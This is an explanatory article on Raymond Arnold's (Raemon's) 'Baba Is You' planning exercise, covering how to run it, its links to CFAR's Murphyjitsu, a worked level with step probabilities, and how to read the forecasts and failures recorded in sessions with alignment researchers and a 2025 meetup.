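# The "Baba Is You" planning exercise: practice in getting things right on the first try

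## What the exercise trains and why it uses this game

The "Baba Is You" planning exercise is a two-to-three-hour practice in getting a plan right on the first try. The player studies a level of a puzzle video game, writes down a complete solution before making any moves, and estimates how likely each step is to go as expected. The player then carries out the plan, sees where it went wrong, and spends a while working out which mistakes better thinking would have caught.

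Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, wrote the exercise. Arnold has been a LessWrong organizer since 2011 and works for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Arnold posted the instructions on LessWrong on 24 February 2024 as *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and "Baba is You"*. About six people had tried the exercise by then, including Arnold, who called it experimental but good enough to publish.

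### Where trial and error stops working

People solve most complex problems through a feedback loop of trying something, seeing what happens and correcting course, and Raemon doesn't object to that. *Exercise* acknowledges near the start that working everything out from first principles is usually a bad idea, because a person can think for ages and then learn from five minutes of contact with reality that they were on the wrong track. But feedback can be poor, because an experiment may take a very long time or its results may be too noisy to tell a good change from a lucky one, and sometimes the first attempt has to work.

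Raemon began this line of work with a 2023 post, *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, where a reader suggested sorting feedback loops by speed, noise and richness, meaning how much information comes back from each action. Archery is fast because the arrow lands within a second or two. High-frequency trading is also fast, but the signal is hard to find in the noise. Forecasting is slow and returns only a few bits per question, though forecasters can learn more by writing out their reasoning beforehand and using the answer to correct the whole chain of thought. The Baba Is You exercise uses much the same method. A player learns little from a failed attempt alone, but with a written plan and a probability for each step, the player can go back and find the belief that was wrong.

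When feedback loops are poor, Raemon suggests asking yourself before you start how you expect the plan to turn out. In a confusing domain, that question often brings the likely failures to mind, and fixing them on paper is often faster than running the whole plan, seeing it fail and starting over.

This comes from a worry about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Raemon thinks that many newcomers see no way to make progress on its more theoretical questions, so they drift into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, or into evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, because those "at least have a feedback loop". Quick results are satisfying even when they don't help answer the question a person set out to answer. Researchers disagree about how much of alignment must succeed on a first critical try.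 Raemon wants the exercise to supply some building blocks for thinking when a first try must succeed, but doesn't know whether the skill will carry over from a game.

### The four skills

Raemon says the exercise combines four skills: planmaking, calibration, an inner sense of surprise, and patience. Planmaking is Raemon's word for writing out every step of a course of action before acting. The plan runs from the first move to the winning one, with a branch or two where the player cannot predict a step's result.

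Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If a well-calibrated player marks ten steps at 70 percent, about seven of them go as expected. Calibration alone does not make someone a good planner, since a person who gives every plan a 10 percent chance and fails nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated. The estimates become useful when the player notices a low one, returns to that step and looks for something better.

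The idea of consulting an inner sense of surprise comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for its workshops on reasoning. Arnold, in *Inner Simulator / Surprise-o-meter*, defines it as a technique for checking how surprised you would be by a particular outcome. According to the longer account in the *Murphyjitsu* chapter of CFAR's handbook, the mind builds a model of how things work from a person's experience, and its judgments come as feelings. For example, most people who imagine buying food for twenty-five guests immediately feel a difference between ten showing up and seventy showing up, without calculating. CFAR suggests rating such feelings from one to ten until you can tell a three from a five.

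CFAR warns that the inner simulator produces confident answers even about things outside a person's experience. Many drivers slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. Similarly, a player facing an unfamiliar object in a game may feel calm about a step because of experience with another game, where that kind of object behaved differently.

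Raemon (2024), in *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, describes patience, one of the four skills, as the ability to sit with a confusing, uncomfortable problem when every instinct is to pick some solution and get moving. Raemon admits to still being bad at it. While working through a book of physics puzzles, Raemon would feel fairly sure of an answer, check it out of impatience, and more often than not be wrong. Raemon later experienced a different state, in which the model of the problem was so clear that any other answer would have been a surprise. The same contrast appears in Baba Is You, where players who have not understood a level talk themselves into dubious premises, while the true solution often feels clear and inevitable.

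One commenter, aysja, explained that feeling as the moment when a single idea satisfies all the constraints a player has been holding in mind, which would make it decent evidence that the idea is right. Another, azergante, replied with an experiment by Laukkonen and colleagues, in which 300 participants judged statements to be truer when a solved anagram accompanied them, even if the statements were false. The effect was strongest in people who reported an "Aha!" moment. Since the feeling can come from something unrelated to whether an idea is right, it helps to have written down a probability to check it against.

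### A close relative: Murphyjitsu

*Exercise* compares the combination of skills to Murphyjitsu, a CFAR technique whose name combines Murphy's law ("anything that can go wrong, will go wrong") with jujitsu. The user picks a goal, outlines a plan in concrete steps, and then imagines receiving a message from months in the future that the plan has failed. If the news would not be a complete shock, the user explains how the failure happened, adds one action to the plan that would prevent it, and imagines failure again. The plan is good enough when its failure would be a complete shock.

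Murphyjitsu is odd in that the user treats an imagined failure as a fact. Simply asking people what might go wrong works badly. In a study CFAR cites, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Their average estimate was 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people think of more plausible routes to an outcome when they imagine it has already happened, and the psychologist Gary Klein built the "premortem" for organizations on the same idea. This evidence supports one ingredient of Murphyjitsu, but for the technique as a whole, CFAR reports strong anecdotes and no formal research.

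Raemon says only that the exercise has a somewhat different flavor from Murphyjitsu, but the two differ in several practical ways. A person doing Murphyjitsu imagines that a whole plan has failed and looks for the story behind the failure. The Baba Is You player goes through the plan one step at a time and asks what else might happen at each, which is what Raemon means by surprise anticipation. The player also has to commit to numbers, while Murphyjitsu stops at a feeling. Players find out the same afternoon whether their plan worked, whereas someone who uses Murphyjitsu on a plan to change jobs may wait a year, by which time many other things have changed.

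### Rules that the player can push around

Arvi Teikari, a Finnish developer who publishes as Hempuli, released Baba Is You in March 2019. Each level is a grid that fits on one screen and holds objects such as walls, rocks, water, a flag and, usually, a small white creature called Baba. The grid also holds blocks with words on them. When blocks line up, across or down, to form a valid sentence of at least three words, that sentence becomes a rule. BABA IS YOU puts Baba under the player's control. WALL IS STOP makes walls solid. FLAG IS WIN makes the flag the goal. The player finishes the level by bringing whatever is YOU onto the same square as whatever is WIN.

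The player can change the rules by pushing the word blocks. If the player pushes STOP out of its line, Baba can walk through walls. Replacing FLAG with ROCK in FLAG IS WIN makes the rocks the goal, while the sentence ROCK IS FLAG turns every rock on the screen into a flag. If the player breaks up BABA IS YOU with no other YOU sentence in place, they control nothing and usually have to undo the move or restart. Objects have no properties of their own. Teikari first planned for ice to melt near lava automatically, but then decided that the game was more interesting if everything depended on the sentences. Some sentences sit in corners where the player can't reach them, so they hold for the whole level.

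Suppose a solid wall separates Baba from the flag. WALL IS STOP is out of reach in a corner, but FLAG IS WIN and a loose WALL block are on Baba's side. A newcomer might plan to replace FLAG with WALL, making the wall the goal. The newcomer understands each word correctly, but the plan fails because Baba must stand on the goal's square to win and cannot enter a solid wall. In ordinary play most people would discover this by walking into the wall, but a careful player can find the mistake on paper.

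### Between Sudoku and Twenty Questions

A commenter on the exercise explained why this game suits it well by placing puzzles on a scale from logic to exploration. Sudoku is at the logic end because the solver has all the necessary information from the start and can check the answer alone. A careful solver should never be surprised by how the rules behave. At the exploration end are Twenty Questions, Mastermind and Guess Who?, where one side withholds information and the other has to draw it out. Nobody could plan a whole game of Twenty Questions in advance in any useful detail.

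The exercise needs a game that shows the player enough to write a detailed plan but can still surprise them when they carry it out. Baba Is You is mostly a logic puzzle. The whole level is visible at once, and most of the difficulty lies in working out what follows from the rules. But the game also introduces new mechanics (rules for how an object or word behaves) as it goes along, and players normally learn them by trying them. The words give some clue to what a new mechanic does, so someone who has never seen SINK in action can still form a reasonable idea of what WATER IS SINK will do.

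The commenter thought most puzzle video games lean further toward exploration. Each series of puzzles in *The Witness* depends on a hidden rule that the player has to infer by experiment, after which most of the puzzles are easy. *The Talos Principle* comes closer to suiting the exercise, but players cannot always see an entire puzzle before starting, and the components' appearance reveals less about what they do. Raemon agreed with the analysis and was still praising it six months later.

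A level's place on the scale also depends on the player. For someone who already knows every mechanic in it, the level is nearly a Sudoku and offers little practice in anticipating surprises. Raemon therefore prefers people who have never played the game, and gives everyone else a level they haven't played, ideally with at least one mechanic that is new to them.

Raemon later passed on someone else's observation that Baba Is You has an unusual number of levels that suggest a few particular solutions, all of them dead ends. In many puzzle games, by contrast, a player is completely stuck until the answer suddenly becomes obvious. The difference may be partly because Teikari often started from an amusing solution and then built a level around it, though Raemon was unsure whether to credit the game's mechanics or its designer. These levels give the player practice in doubting attractive ideas,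 which is why Raemon values the game as training for research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

A typical dead end is a part of a level that is easy to start fiddling with and opens up new options, but not the ones needed to win. Raemon describes these in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, a post from later in 2024. Forward chaining, which means starting from whatever one can do now, leads players into them. Backchaining, which means reasoning from the winning position to the steps that must come before it, is often faster. Raemon grants that puzzles are more deliberately counterintuitive than the world is on average, so falling for a red herring is not entirely the player's fault.

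### The exercise in Raemon's wider programme

The 2023 post started from the claim that hard things are hard because they have bad feedback loops, and that some of the most important work, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, has the worst ones. Raemon predicted that people could still learn to think better about such problems if they invented better feedback loops and practiced. The first attempt used puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, which readers can solve without much formal mathematics. Raemon aimed to reach 95 percent confidence before looking up each answer, then reflected on how the puzzle could have been solved better. Raemon also used two larger feedback loops, checking whether the puzzles were getting easier and whether the day job was going better. The work has since been collected in a series, *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*.

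Early in 2024 Raemon spent six weeks trying to turn this into a training programme, and described the work in *Rationality Research Report*, published about half an hour after the exercise. The programme was meant to get more and better hours of thought from people working on existential risk. Raemon had found deliberate practice exhausting (one set of physics puzzles took 40 hours over two weeks before any improvement showed) and was looking for skills that people could pick up in about a week. The leading candidate was making plans ten times better than one's current plans, and the Baba Is You exercise was meant to help people build up to that.

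The method alternated exercises of about three hours, each with a clear right answer, with longer sessions on real goals. Raemon wanted the exercises to be as different from one another as possible, so that people would learn how to approach new problems rather than just get good at one kind of puzzle. Other exercises included answering graduate-level science questions and finding a bug in a small program without running it. The planning exercise was tested in one-to-one sessions with three scholars from MATS, a programme that matches junior alignment researchers with mentors and was then running at Lighthaven.

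A commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* objected to the emphasis on feedback, arguing that feedback loops work well in engineering, where people know their goal and can close in on it, but much less well in early science, where much of the difficulty is that nobody yet knows what the goal looks like. The commenter thought alignment was more like early science. Baba Is You is mostly like engineering, because although a complete beginner has to guess what winning consists of, every level has a winning position that the player can reason backwards from.

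## How to run the exercise, from choosing a level to the debrief

Players don't touch the arrow keys for most of a session. Raemon recommends reading the whole procedure first, so that players can see how the steps fit together before thinking about them one at a time. Players write their answers on a worksheet, and the current version of the worksheet is stricter than the 2024 post in several ways.

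### Choosing a level

Raemon prefers players who are complete newcomers. They have to work out from the screen how the game behaves, including what it means to win, so they should not look anything up beforehand. Raemon made a beginner level for them. In the paid game, *Exercise* has the newcomer press Escape when the opening animation starts, because the animation gives a little away, and return to the map. To load the beginner level, the newcomer chooses "Play Levels", then "Get new levels", then "Use level code", and enters K9RG-G8K2. People who have played a little can use "Tiny Pond" (44YI-7VH7) or "The River" (98x8-I1IC).

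A free version of the game with redrawn graphics runs in a web browser. Its custom-level menu has one level for newcomers, one for people with some experience and one for people who are very good at puzzles.

Raemon picked out these levels because the obvious choices had worked badly. At first, newcomers started at the beginning of the game and everyone else continued from where they had stopped. But the opening levels are tutorials that force each mechanic on the player, which leaves little to plan. Returning players were left with unusually hard levels, because people tend to stop playing when they get stuck. One workshop participant chose a level like this, struggled for two hours, looked up the solution and decided that they could never have found it. They were the only person at that workshop to rate the exercise poorly. Such a session also leaves little to review, because there was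 no clue the player could have used.

Raemon does not rule these levels out, and told a commenter who had no others left that they could still learn something from a hard one even if every attempt failed. The commenter replied that they had already spent hours staring at theirs without making a move, much as the exercise requires, and had no promising ideas left. Players who have run out of other levels can now browse ones that other people have made.

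They can also try another game. Raemon thinks the exercise works best when puzzles come in separate chunks and the player can see most of a puzzle at once. One commenter suggested *Causality*, which has few mechanics, involves no chance and shows everything at the start, but worried that some details, such as what an astronaut does when the way forward is blocked, allow several equally good guesses, so a wrong one reveals little about the player's thinking. Raemon was working on a separate exercise for the opening of *Patrick's Parabox*, but found the rest of that game unsuitable. Another commenter aimed to finish *Subnautica*, a survival game, and *Outer Wilds*, an exploration game, without ever failing. The commenter failed at both, and blamed the death in *Subnautica* on one unexpected mechanic, one careless measurement and a lack of backup plans.

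### Looking before planning

The worksheet starts with a ten-minute timer. Until it ends, the player only looks at the level and writes down every detail that seems relevant, such as which sentences are on the screen, which blocks Baba can reach and which objects have no sentence about them.

They should also livelog. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024), written by a research lead at the AI safety research group Timaeus who attended one of Raemon's workshops, describes this as writing down all the thoughts you have as you think. The log gives players more to review later, when they know the answer and can easily misremember their earlier beliefs. One player recorded their screen while talking aloud and labeled written notes as assumptions, plans or realizations.

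The worksheet requires at least two hypotheses for each uncertainty, each with its own probability. Raemon suggests logging these on Fatebook, a website for recording predictions. Suppose a player sees GHOST IS MOVE for the first time. The ghost might walk by itself, it might copy Baba's steps, or Baba might now be able to push it. The first guess is correct. *Baba Is Universal* (Abel and Hendrickson, 2024), a paper on how hard the game is for a computer to solve, describes such an object as advancing one square each turn and bouncing back when it cannot go forward.

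Raemon prefers three hypotheses to two. People with only one get tunnel vision, and people with two tend to treat every new fact as a point for one side or the other. Once they have three, they find it much easier to come up with more. Each hypothesis has to be something the player could actually believe.

### The plan, its price and its probabilities

The player then writes the plan as a series of steps. If a step might have two results, the plan includes an instruction for each. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* warns against writing a branch for every eventuality, because the exercise would take far too long. The most likely route and one or two backups are enough.

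In the original post, players decided for themselves when a plan was good enough to try. The worksheet sets a target of 95 percent confidence, although a player who can only get to 60 should write 60. It also asks players to imagine that every move costs $5,000 and takes a week of research time. A level that takes twenty moves would cost $100,000 and take almost five months even with a perfect plan, and exploratory moves would add to both. This gives players a reason to think first, which they have little of when they can move around without penalty, as in a normal puzzle game.

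A player who has no idea what to do, or has a nagging feeling that there must be a faster way, stops, sets another ten-minute timer and tries to list at least ten strategies for approaching the problem. Raemon calls this metastrategic brainstorming. The list might include breaking the level into subgoals, asking what a smart friend would do, writing down as many dumb ideas as possible and getting a snack. In *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* (2024), Raemon describes giving people only a few examples like these at first, because the important skill is inventing a strategy when no familiar one fits.

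Next, the player goes back through the plan, puts a probability on each step and asks what else might happen there. If some other outcome now seems likelier than the planned one, the player changes the plan. Just before the attempt, the worksheet asks for three forecasts about it as a whole:

- how likely the plan is to succeed;
- how likely an unforeseen surprise is, meaning something the player had not listed even as a possibility;
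- how likely a slip in execution is, such as pushing a block one square too far.

Raemon makes the forecasts about surprises and slips for most plans, whether or not they involve a game. Thinking about slips separately also makes it harder to mistake pressing the wrong key for bad reasoning afterwards.

### A worked level

Suppose a wall surrounds a flag. BABA IS YOU and FLAG IS WIN are in a corner where Baba can't reach them. The three words of WALL IS STOP lie in a row on open ground, with a loose PUSH block nearby. A newcomer writes a three-step plan: push STOP away, walk through the wall, and touch the flag.

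The newcomer gives a probability of 0.6 that pushing STOP away cancels the rule, 0.8 that Baba can then cross the wall, and 0.7 that touching the flag wins. Each number assumes that the step before it worked, so the newcomer can multiply them to get the probability that the whole plan works. The result is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is more likely than not to work.

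The newcomer now asks what else could happen when Baba pushes STOP, and divides the remaining 0.4 among three possibilities. The words might all slide along together and leave the sentence intact (0.15). The wall might stay solid until another word takes STOP's place (0.15). Or the sentences might be captions that have no effect (0.1).

Two of these change the plan. If Baba stands above STOP and pushes it down out of the row, the words cannot slide along together. "Push STOP away" therefore becomes "push STOP down from above", and the estimate for that step rises to 0.75. The other change is a backup in case the wall stays solid until another word fills the gap. Baba can push the loose block into the gap to make WALL IS PUSH, then push through the wall.

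The newcomer cannot do anything about the captions, but thinking about them changes the other estimates. If moving STOP cancels the rule, the sentences on the screen are the rules. A wall with no sentence about it is then probably harmless, and FLAG IS WIN probably means what it seems to mean.

| Step | First estimate | After listing alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Moving STOP cancels the rule | 0.60 | 0.75 |
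| Baba can then cross the wall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Touching the flag wins | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The newcomer puts the probability of needing the backup at 0.15 and the probability that it would then lead to a win at 0.6, so the backup adds 0.09 and brings the total to 0.73. A 0.05 probability of a slip lowers the total to about 0.69.

This is twice the original figure and still far from 95 percent. A plan with three uncertain steps reaches 95 percent only if each step has about a 98 percent chance of working, and a plan with ten needs about 99.5 percent on each. To get there honestly, the newcomer needs fewer uncertain steps or better evidence, rather than just higher estimates. Some evidence is already on the screen. For example, BABA IS YOU makes much more sense as a rule about who the player controls than as a caption.

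The revised plan would work in the real game, where the wall is solid only while WALL IS STOP is in effect. The first draft did not specify which direction to push STOP. A pushed block also pushes the next one along, so a newcomer who pushed STOP from the end of the row would have moved the whole sentence sideways and left the wall solid.

### Playing it, trying again and looking back

Then the player carries out the plan. Participants using Raemon's worksheet are supposed to call Raemon over before they start, so that someone is watching. If the plan fails, the player reexamines its assumptions, spends another ten minutes brainstorming strategies, and writes a new plan with new probabilities. After three earnest attempts, *Exercise* lets the player move around and experiment freely.

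A commenter suggested that players at that point play around only until they learn one new thing that would let them write a better plan, then stop and plan again, instead of giving up on planning. Raemon agreed that this was better for anyone with enough time and explained that the original rule came from a workshop where the group eventually had to move on. In the invented level, a stuck player might push STOP down just to see whether the wall still blocks Baba, then plan the rest.

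Someone who did the exercise at a meetup in 2025 suggested writing two or three small experiments into the plan from the start, as researchers often do, but wondered whether this would defeat the purpose of anticipating surprises. It might, since a player who can test how a mechanic behaves has less reason to predict it. Keeping the price of $5,000 a move would at least make the player choose the experiments carefully.

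The debrief takes at least ten minutes, whether or not the player won, and Raemon considers it the most important part. After the first run, the player writes down what surprised them and whether they now understand why it happened. They look for clues that could have warned them and ask what kind of thinking would have noticed those clues. For example, a player who moved the whole sentence sideways might notice that the three blocks had been touching all along.

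After the final run, the player writes out the solution and all the steps they took to find it. They compare these with the fewest steps that a smarter, more skilled version of themselves would have needed. They can use the livelog to look for the earliest moment when they could have found the key idea.

Finally, the player looks for the broadest lesson the session supports. For example, "When you plan to move something, write down what else will move with it" might be useful both in the game and outside it. "Push words from above" is no help outside the game, and "question your assumptions" is too vague to help anywhere. One commenter found the long list of debrief questions intimidating, and Raemon replied that they were only suggestions and people could write their own.

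Raemon recommends doing the exercise a couple of times, perhaps with different puzzle games, and then making a plan for a real goal that feels hard or confusing. That tends to take days, not hours.

### When a session goes wrong

Sometimes the level is too familiar. One person at the 2025 meetup remembered how everything in "Tiny Pond" worked and was nearly certain about every step. They still found it worthwhile to write out a complete solution, but they got no practice in anticipating surprises. A level with an unfamiliar word would have suited them better. The player, a mathematics PhD student, also suspected that puzzles were too much like their ordinary training and wanted to try the exercise on something completely foreign, such as making a wooden chair.

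Other plans have a beginning and an end but no workable middle. One player kept making such plans and spent a long time trying to fill the gap, when the whole approach was impossible and it was better to start again. Another player spent hours on a single obstacle in a late level and eventually won by a completely different route. One commenter said these plans are tempting because in most puzzle games, players can infer a lot about the one missing step from the start and the end. Many Baba Is You levels have two missing steps with an unknown position between them, so the player can see only one side of each.

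It helps to give the gap its own line in the plan and an honest probability of success. "Get past this somehow" might warrant 10 percent, though the junior researchers in Raemon's early sessions tended to give their doubtful assumptions 70 percent. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* also suggests pretending that your favorite solution is impossible and asking what you would guess next. The Timaeus researcher was convinced that only one solution could work until it failed in the game, and found the right answer immediately after giving it up.

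Impatience is harder to fix, and a vague plan made in a hurry can rest on a wrong assumption. Raemon suggests taking deep breaths and, before checking an answer, writing a sentence about how well you understand it. Someone who writes "probably right, but I have some doubts" is not ready to move. Raemon also tells workshop participants to take naps, or at least lie down in a dark room. Acting right away is sometimes the right decision, but Raemon wants people to be able to wait when it isn't.

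### Running it for a group

Raemon thinks the exercise would suit a meetup if the organizer has read the instructions carefully and done it once. A rationality group in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, tried this in 2025, and its organizer found the session very easy to run. The organizer recommends supplying paper and pens and asking people to bring laptops. People can share laptops, since they spend most of the session looking at a level without playing it. The group wrote on paper instead of using the online worksheet, and one member who had done "Tiny Pond" beforehand took Raemon's role.

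They did two rounds, with some people working alone and others in pairs. Most of them were new to the game or rusty, so they spent half an hour on ordinary play between rounds. Ordinary play gives people a better feel for the rules, but it also reveals some of the mechanics they could have practiced predicting. A group of complete newcomers might do the first round before anyone plays.

Many attendees found the exercise artificial because in real research they would always try things out first. Next time, the member who stood in for Raemon would emphasize problems where trying things out costs too much. An organizer can do that by announcing the price of a move before anyone looks at a level and keeping a running total on the wall.

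## How to read the predictions, and what recorded attempts showed

At the end of a session, the player can compare their probabilities with what happened to get some idea of how overconfident they were. Readers have argued most about the comparison from three sessions that Raemon ran in early 2024 and described that July in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*.

### Nine plans that failed

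Three junior alignment researchers each did the exercise one-on-one with Raemon. Two were new to the game. The third had played before and started near the level where they had left off.

Each of them studied a hard level for a while and said it looked basically impossible unless some assumption was true. They didn't really believe the assumption, but they put it at 70 percent, carried out the plan and failed because the assumption was false. Each then found a different assumption, which they would have thought unlikely if the level hadn't now seemed unsolvable without it. They said 70 percent again and failed again. The third round went the same way, so all nine forecasts were wrong. At some point, one person lowered the estimate to 60 percent because the last one had been wrong.

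Raemon was most interested in a jump that people made out loud, more than once, from "I wouldn't normally think this was likely" to 70 percent. Raemon calls this "mentally slipping sideways into a more convenient world". The number was low enough to leave some deniability and high enough to justify going ahead.

The first version of the post made the record look worse than it was. A reader, Stefan De Young, asked whether the participants had been able to play the tutorial levels normally first. Raemon answered that the newcomers had solved the first couple of levels by the same method, planning before they moved, and only then reached the hard one. Raemon conceded that this weakened the story's rhetorical force and added it to the post. The nine failures therefore come only from hard levels, though the newcomers' success on the much easier opening levels doesn't excuse their later forecasts.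 The account also relies on what a facilitator remembered months later, and the facilitator had forgotten at least this one relevant detail when writing it.

Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young, smart people and got similar results. Raemon gives no count for that group and reports only that someone would typically be 90 percent sure of a plan that then failed.

### Scoring a forecast

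The Brier score is a simple way to grade forecasts. The player writes the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, counts the outcome as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If the thing doesn't happen, a 70 percent forecast scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and a 90 percent forecast scores 0.81. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say "50 percent" every time. The nine forecasts, with one of them at 60 percent, average about 0.48.

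Players can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If a type of plan has a 20 percent chance of working, a player who says 20 percent each time will average 0.16, the best average possible, while a player who says 70 percent will average 0.41.

A single failure says little, but nine in a row is another matter. If all nine had been sound 70 percent forecasts, the chance that every one would fail is 0.3 multiplied by itself nine times, or about one in 51,000. (Counting the one forecast of 60 percent makes it about one in 38,000.)

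That figure assumes that each forecast was right given the failures before it, which is a fair standard for someone who has just watched two plans fail and still says 70 percent. A more generous reading is that each player misunderstood the level in one way that doomed all three of their plans. Then there are only three separate failures, and the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about one in 37. So 70 percent was almost certainly too high on either reading. The right number is much harder to determine. If each attempt had a 25 percent chance of success, all nine would still fail about one time in thirteen, so the plans may not have been hopeless.

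Most players will have results from only one or two levels, so they can learn more from a session by scoring each step they reach as well as the whole plan. In the invented level with the walled-in flag, a newcomer who gave the first step 60 percent and then failed it by pushing the whole sentence sideways would score 0.36 for that step and have nothing to score for the other two. Players therefore need several sessions to collect enough forecasts to say anything about their calibration.

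### "Impossible unless"

One commenter defended part of the participants' reasoning. In a puzzle game, the commenter pointed out, the argument goes like this:

1. The level has a solution.
2. If X were false, it would have no solution.
3. Therefore X is true.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is very safe because someone designed the level to be solved. The participants went wrong on the second premise because they had searched the possibilities much less thoroughly than they thought. Raemon agreed and said the post was meant to make this point. A player who finds no other route should therefore become more confident in X, but the question is how much more.

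Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer. Suppose the player would have given X a 10 percent chance before noticing that the level seemed to depend on it. To keep things simple, suppose also that if X is true, there is no route without it. If X is false, there must be some other route, and the player has overlooked it. Call the chance of overlooking it *m*. After a fruitless search, the probability of X is

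0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × *m*)

| Chance of overlooking a route that exists | Probability of X after finding none |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 92% |

To reach 70 percent, *m* has to be below about 5 percent. A player who says 70 percent is therefore also claiming that if there were another way through the level, they would have found it more than 95 times in 100. Hardly anyone can say that about a hard level with words they have never seen in action. If X had begun at 30 percent, *m* would only have to be below about 18 percent, which a careful player might manage. But the participants described their assumptions as things they wouldn't normally believe, which suggests a lower starting point.

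The second and third forecasts are harder to defend than the first. Once the first assumption turned out to be false, the player knew they had missed a real route. That is direct evidence that *m* is large for this player on this level, and it should have lowered their next estimate a lot. One person lowered their estimate by ten points, and the other two didn't change theirs.

Another commenter reported a much lower success rate. After proving to themselves that a puzzle is impossible, they desperately try unlikely things, and fewer than one in ten work. They thought 70 percent was far too high for a first guess at what a player has misunderstood.

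A player who thinks a level is "impossible unless X" can write down the chance that they have missed another route before giving X a probability. If that chance is 50 percent, searching further is probably more useful than making an attempt. A third commenter suggested a stricter version, in which facilitators use the level editor to mix in some unsolvable levels and players must produce either a solution or a proof that none exists. The commenter expected even lower success rates, since players could no longer assume that every level is solvable.

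### Working on whatever moves

Raemon learned how tempting forward chaining is mainly from playing alone. *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* describes Raemon slipping into it so easily that it was frightening. Raemon reports wasting much less effort after asking what the final stage of a solution would have to look like, and then what the stage just before it would be.

The invented level ends with Baba standing on the flag. Just before that, Baba has to get past the wall, so the wall must either stop being solid or become movable. Both changes depend on the last word of WALL IS STOP. A player who works forward from the start might spend ten minutes on the loose PUSH block because it is close to Baba and slides in every direction.

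Tinkering can feel like progress even when it doesn't solve the problem. On a first problem from *Thinking Physics*, Raemon brainstormed several approaches, tried each one, built models, made estimates and went back over missed considerations. It all felt productive, but the answer was wrong. A study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right. Raemon noticed something similar in games such as *They Are Billions* and *Slay the Spire*. A choice might add ten units of production or damage, which seems like progress until the next stage turns out to require a hundred, and finding that many takes a different kind of thinking.

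One critic thought the nine failures contradicted this advice. The critic argued that the participants had reasoned backwards, with poor results, from the need for a solution to the assumption that would make one possible. They would have learned more, the critic thought, by playing around with a range of possibilities, which is closer to forward chaining. Raemon replied that most of them had been forward chaining in their heads. They imagined moving the accessible pieces, got stuck, and only then came up with the assumption that would let them continue. Raemon had done the same at first.

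Unlike the critic, Raemon was in the room, but Raemon's account is still an outsider's interpretation of what three people were thinking. A livelog from each player would have helped settle the question. The two positions are also closer than they look, because "X must be true or I can't win" does start from the goal, though it skips asking what else could produce the same winning position. In the invented level, someone who works backwards properly finds at least two ways past the wall before committing to either.

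### A more experienced group

Raemon later ran the exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced people in AI safety, several of whom leaned more pessimistic, and thought this group did better overall. One person made a correct plan on the first try. Another got it wrong but had given the plan a suitably low probability of working, which earns a good Brier score.

A third participant, whom Raemon calls Bob, expected the exercise to be hard but doable and believed in learning to think ahead. Bob made three attempts, giving each about a 50 percent chance of success, and all three failed. Three attempts that each have a 50 percent chance of success will all fail one time in eight, so Bob's forecasts weren't obviously wrong. Each scores 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the junior researchers' typical forecast.

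Even so, Bob was shaken. Bob had predicted surprises, but the errors came from sources Bob had not considered at all, even in a small artificial world with plenty of time to think. Bob left unsure whether to believe in long-term planning, and a bit alarmed by how many people talk as if they can model events several steps ahead. According to *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, people commonly come away from the exercise concluding that "you can't think about anything successfully ever".

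Bob's case is a good reason to forecast unforeseen surprises separately, as players now do on the worksheet. A player can be right that a plan has a 50 percent chance of working and still have no idea how it will fail. If Bob had forecast an 80 percent chance of an unforeseen surprise and met one every time, each of those forecasts would have scored 0.04. They would also have been a practical warning, because backup plans only cover the outcomes a player has listed. Someone whose failures keep coming from outside that list should spend less time on backups and more on looking at the level again.

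It is hard to say why this group did better. They were more experienced and some were more pessimistic, but they may also have had easier levels, or a facilitator who had become better at running the session. None of these trials had a comparison group of similar people who played the same levels and could move around freely, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from bad forecasting and how much from levels that most people would have failed anyway.

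### One level, three different results

At the Kitchener-Waterloo meetup in 2025, several people tried the same two levels, "Tiny Pond" and "The River". A mathematics student, kaleb, who had played a bit of the game about five years earlier, found "Tiny Pond" too easy. The organizer, who posts as jenn, had once played about a third of the game. She worked on "Tiny Pond" alone and was still very stuck after two rounds of planning and strategy brainstorming.

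A third attendee, who knew the game but not all the mechanics involved, solved both levels with the first plan they carried out.

That third attendee did nearly the opposite of what happened in the nine failures. They too had plans that looked promising, but they scrapped many of them because the probability was too low or an important part was missing. When they saw that a plan had only about a 10 percent chance, because it needed a mechanic to work in an unlikely way, they looked for something else. They were surprised to have several "aha!" moments without touching the level, since their usual instinct was to explore first. The junior researchers' plans also relied on unlikely assumptions, but they raised their probability estimates and played the plans.

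jenn, who had been stuck in the first round, reached a correct solution to "The River" after one round of planning in the second. This isn't clear evidence of improvement, because a lot had changed in between. The group had spent half an hour on ordinary play, the level was different, and jenn now had a partner, kaleb, who found this level too easy as well. On the page *All of Raemon's Comments + Replies*, Raemon asks whether jenn learned anything useful. jenn replies that the session felt productive because it turned a vague approach to planning into definite steps, such as setting timers and writing down probabilities.

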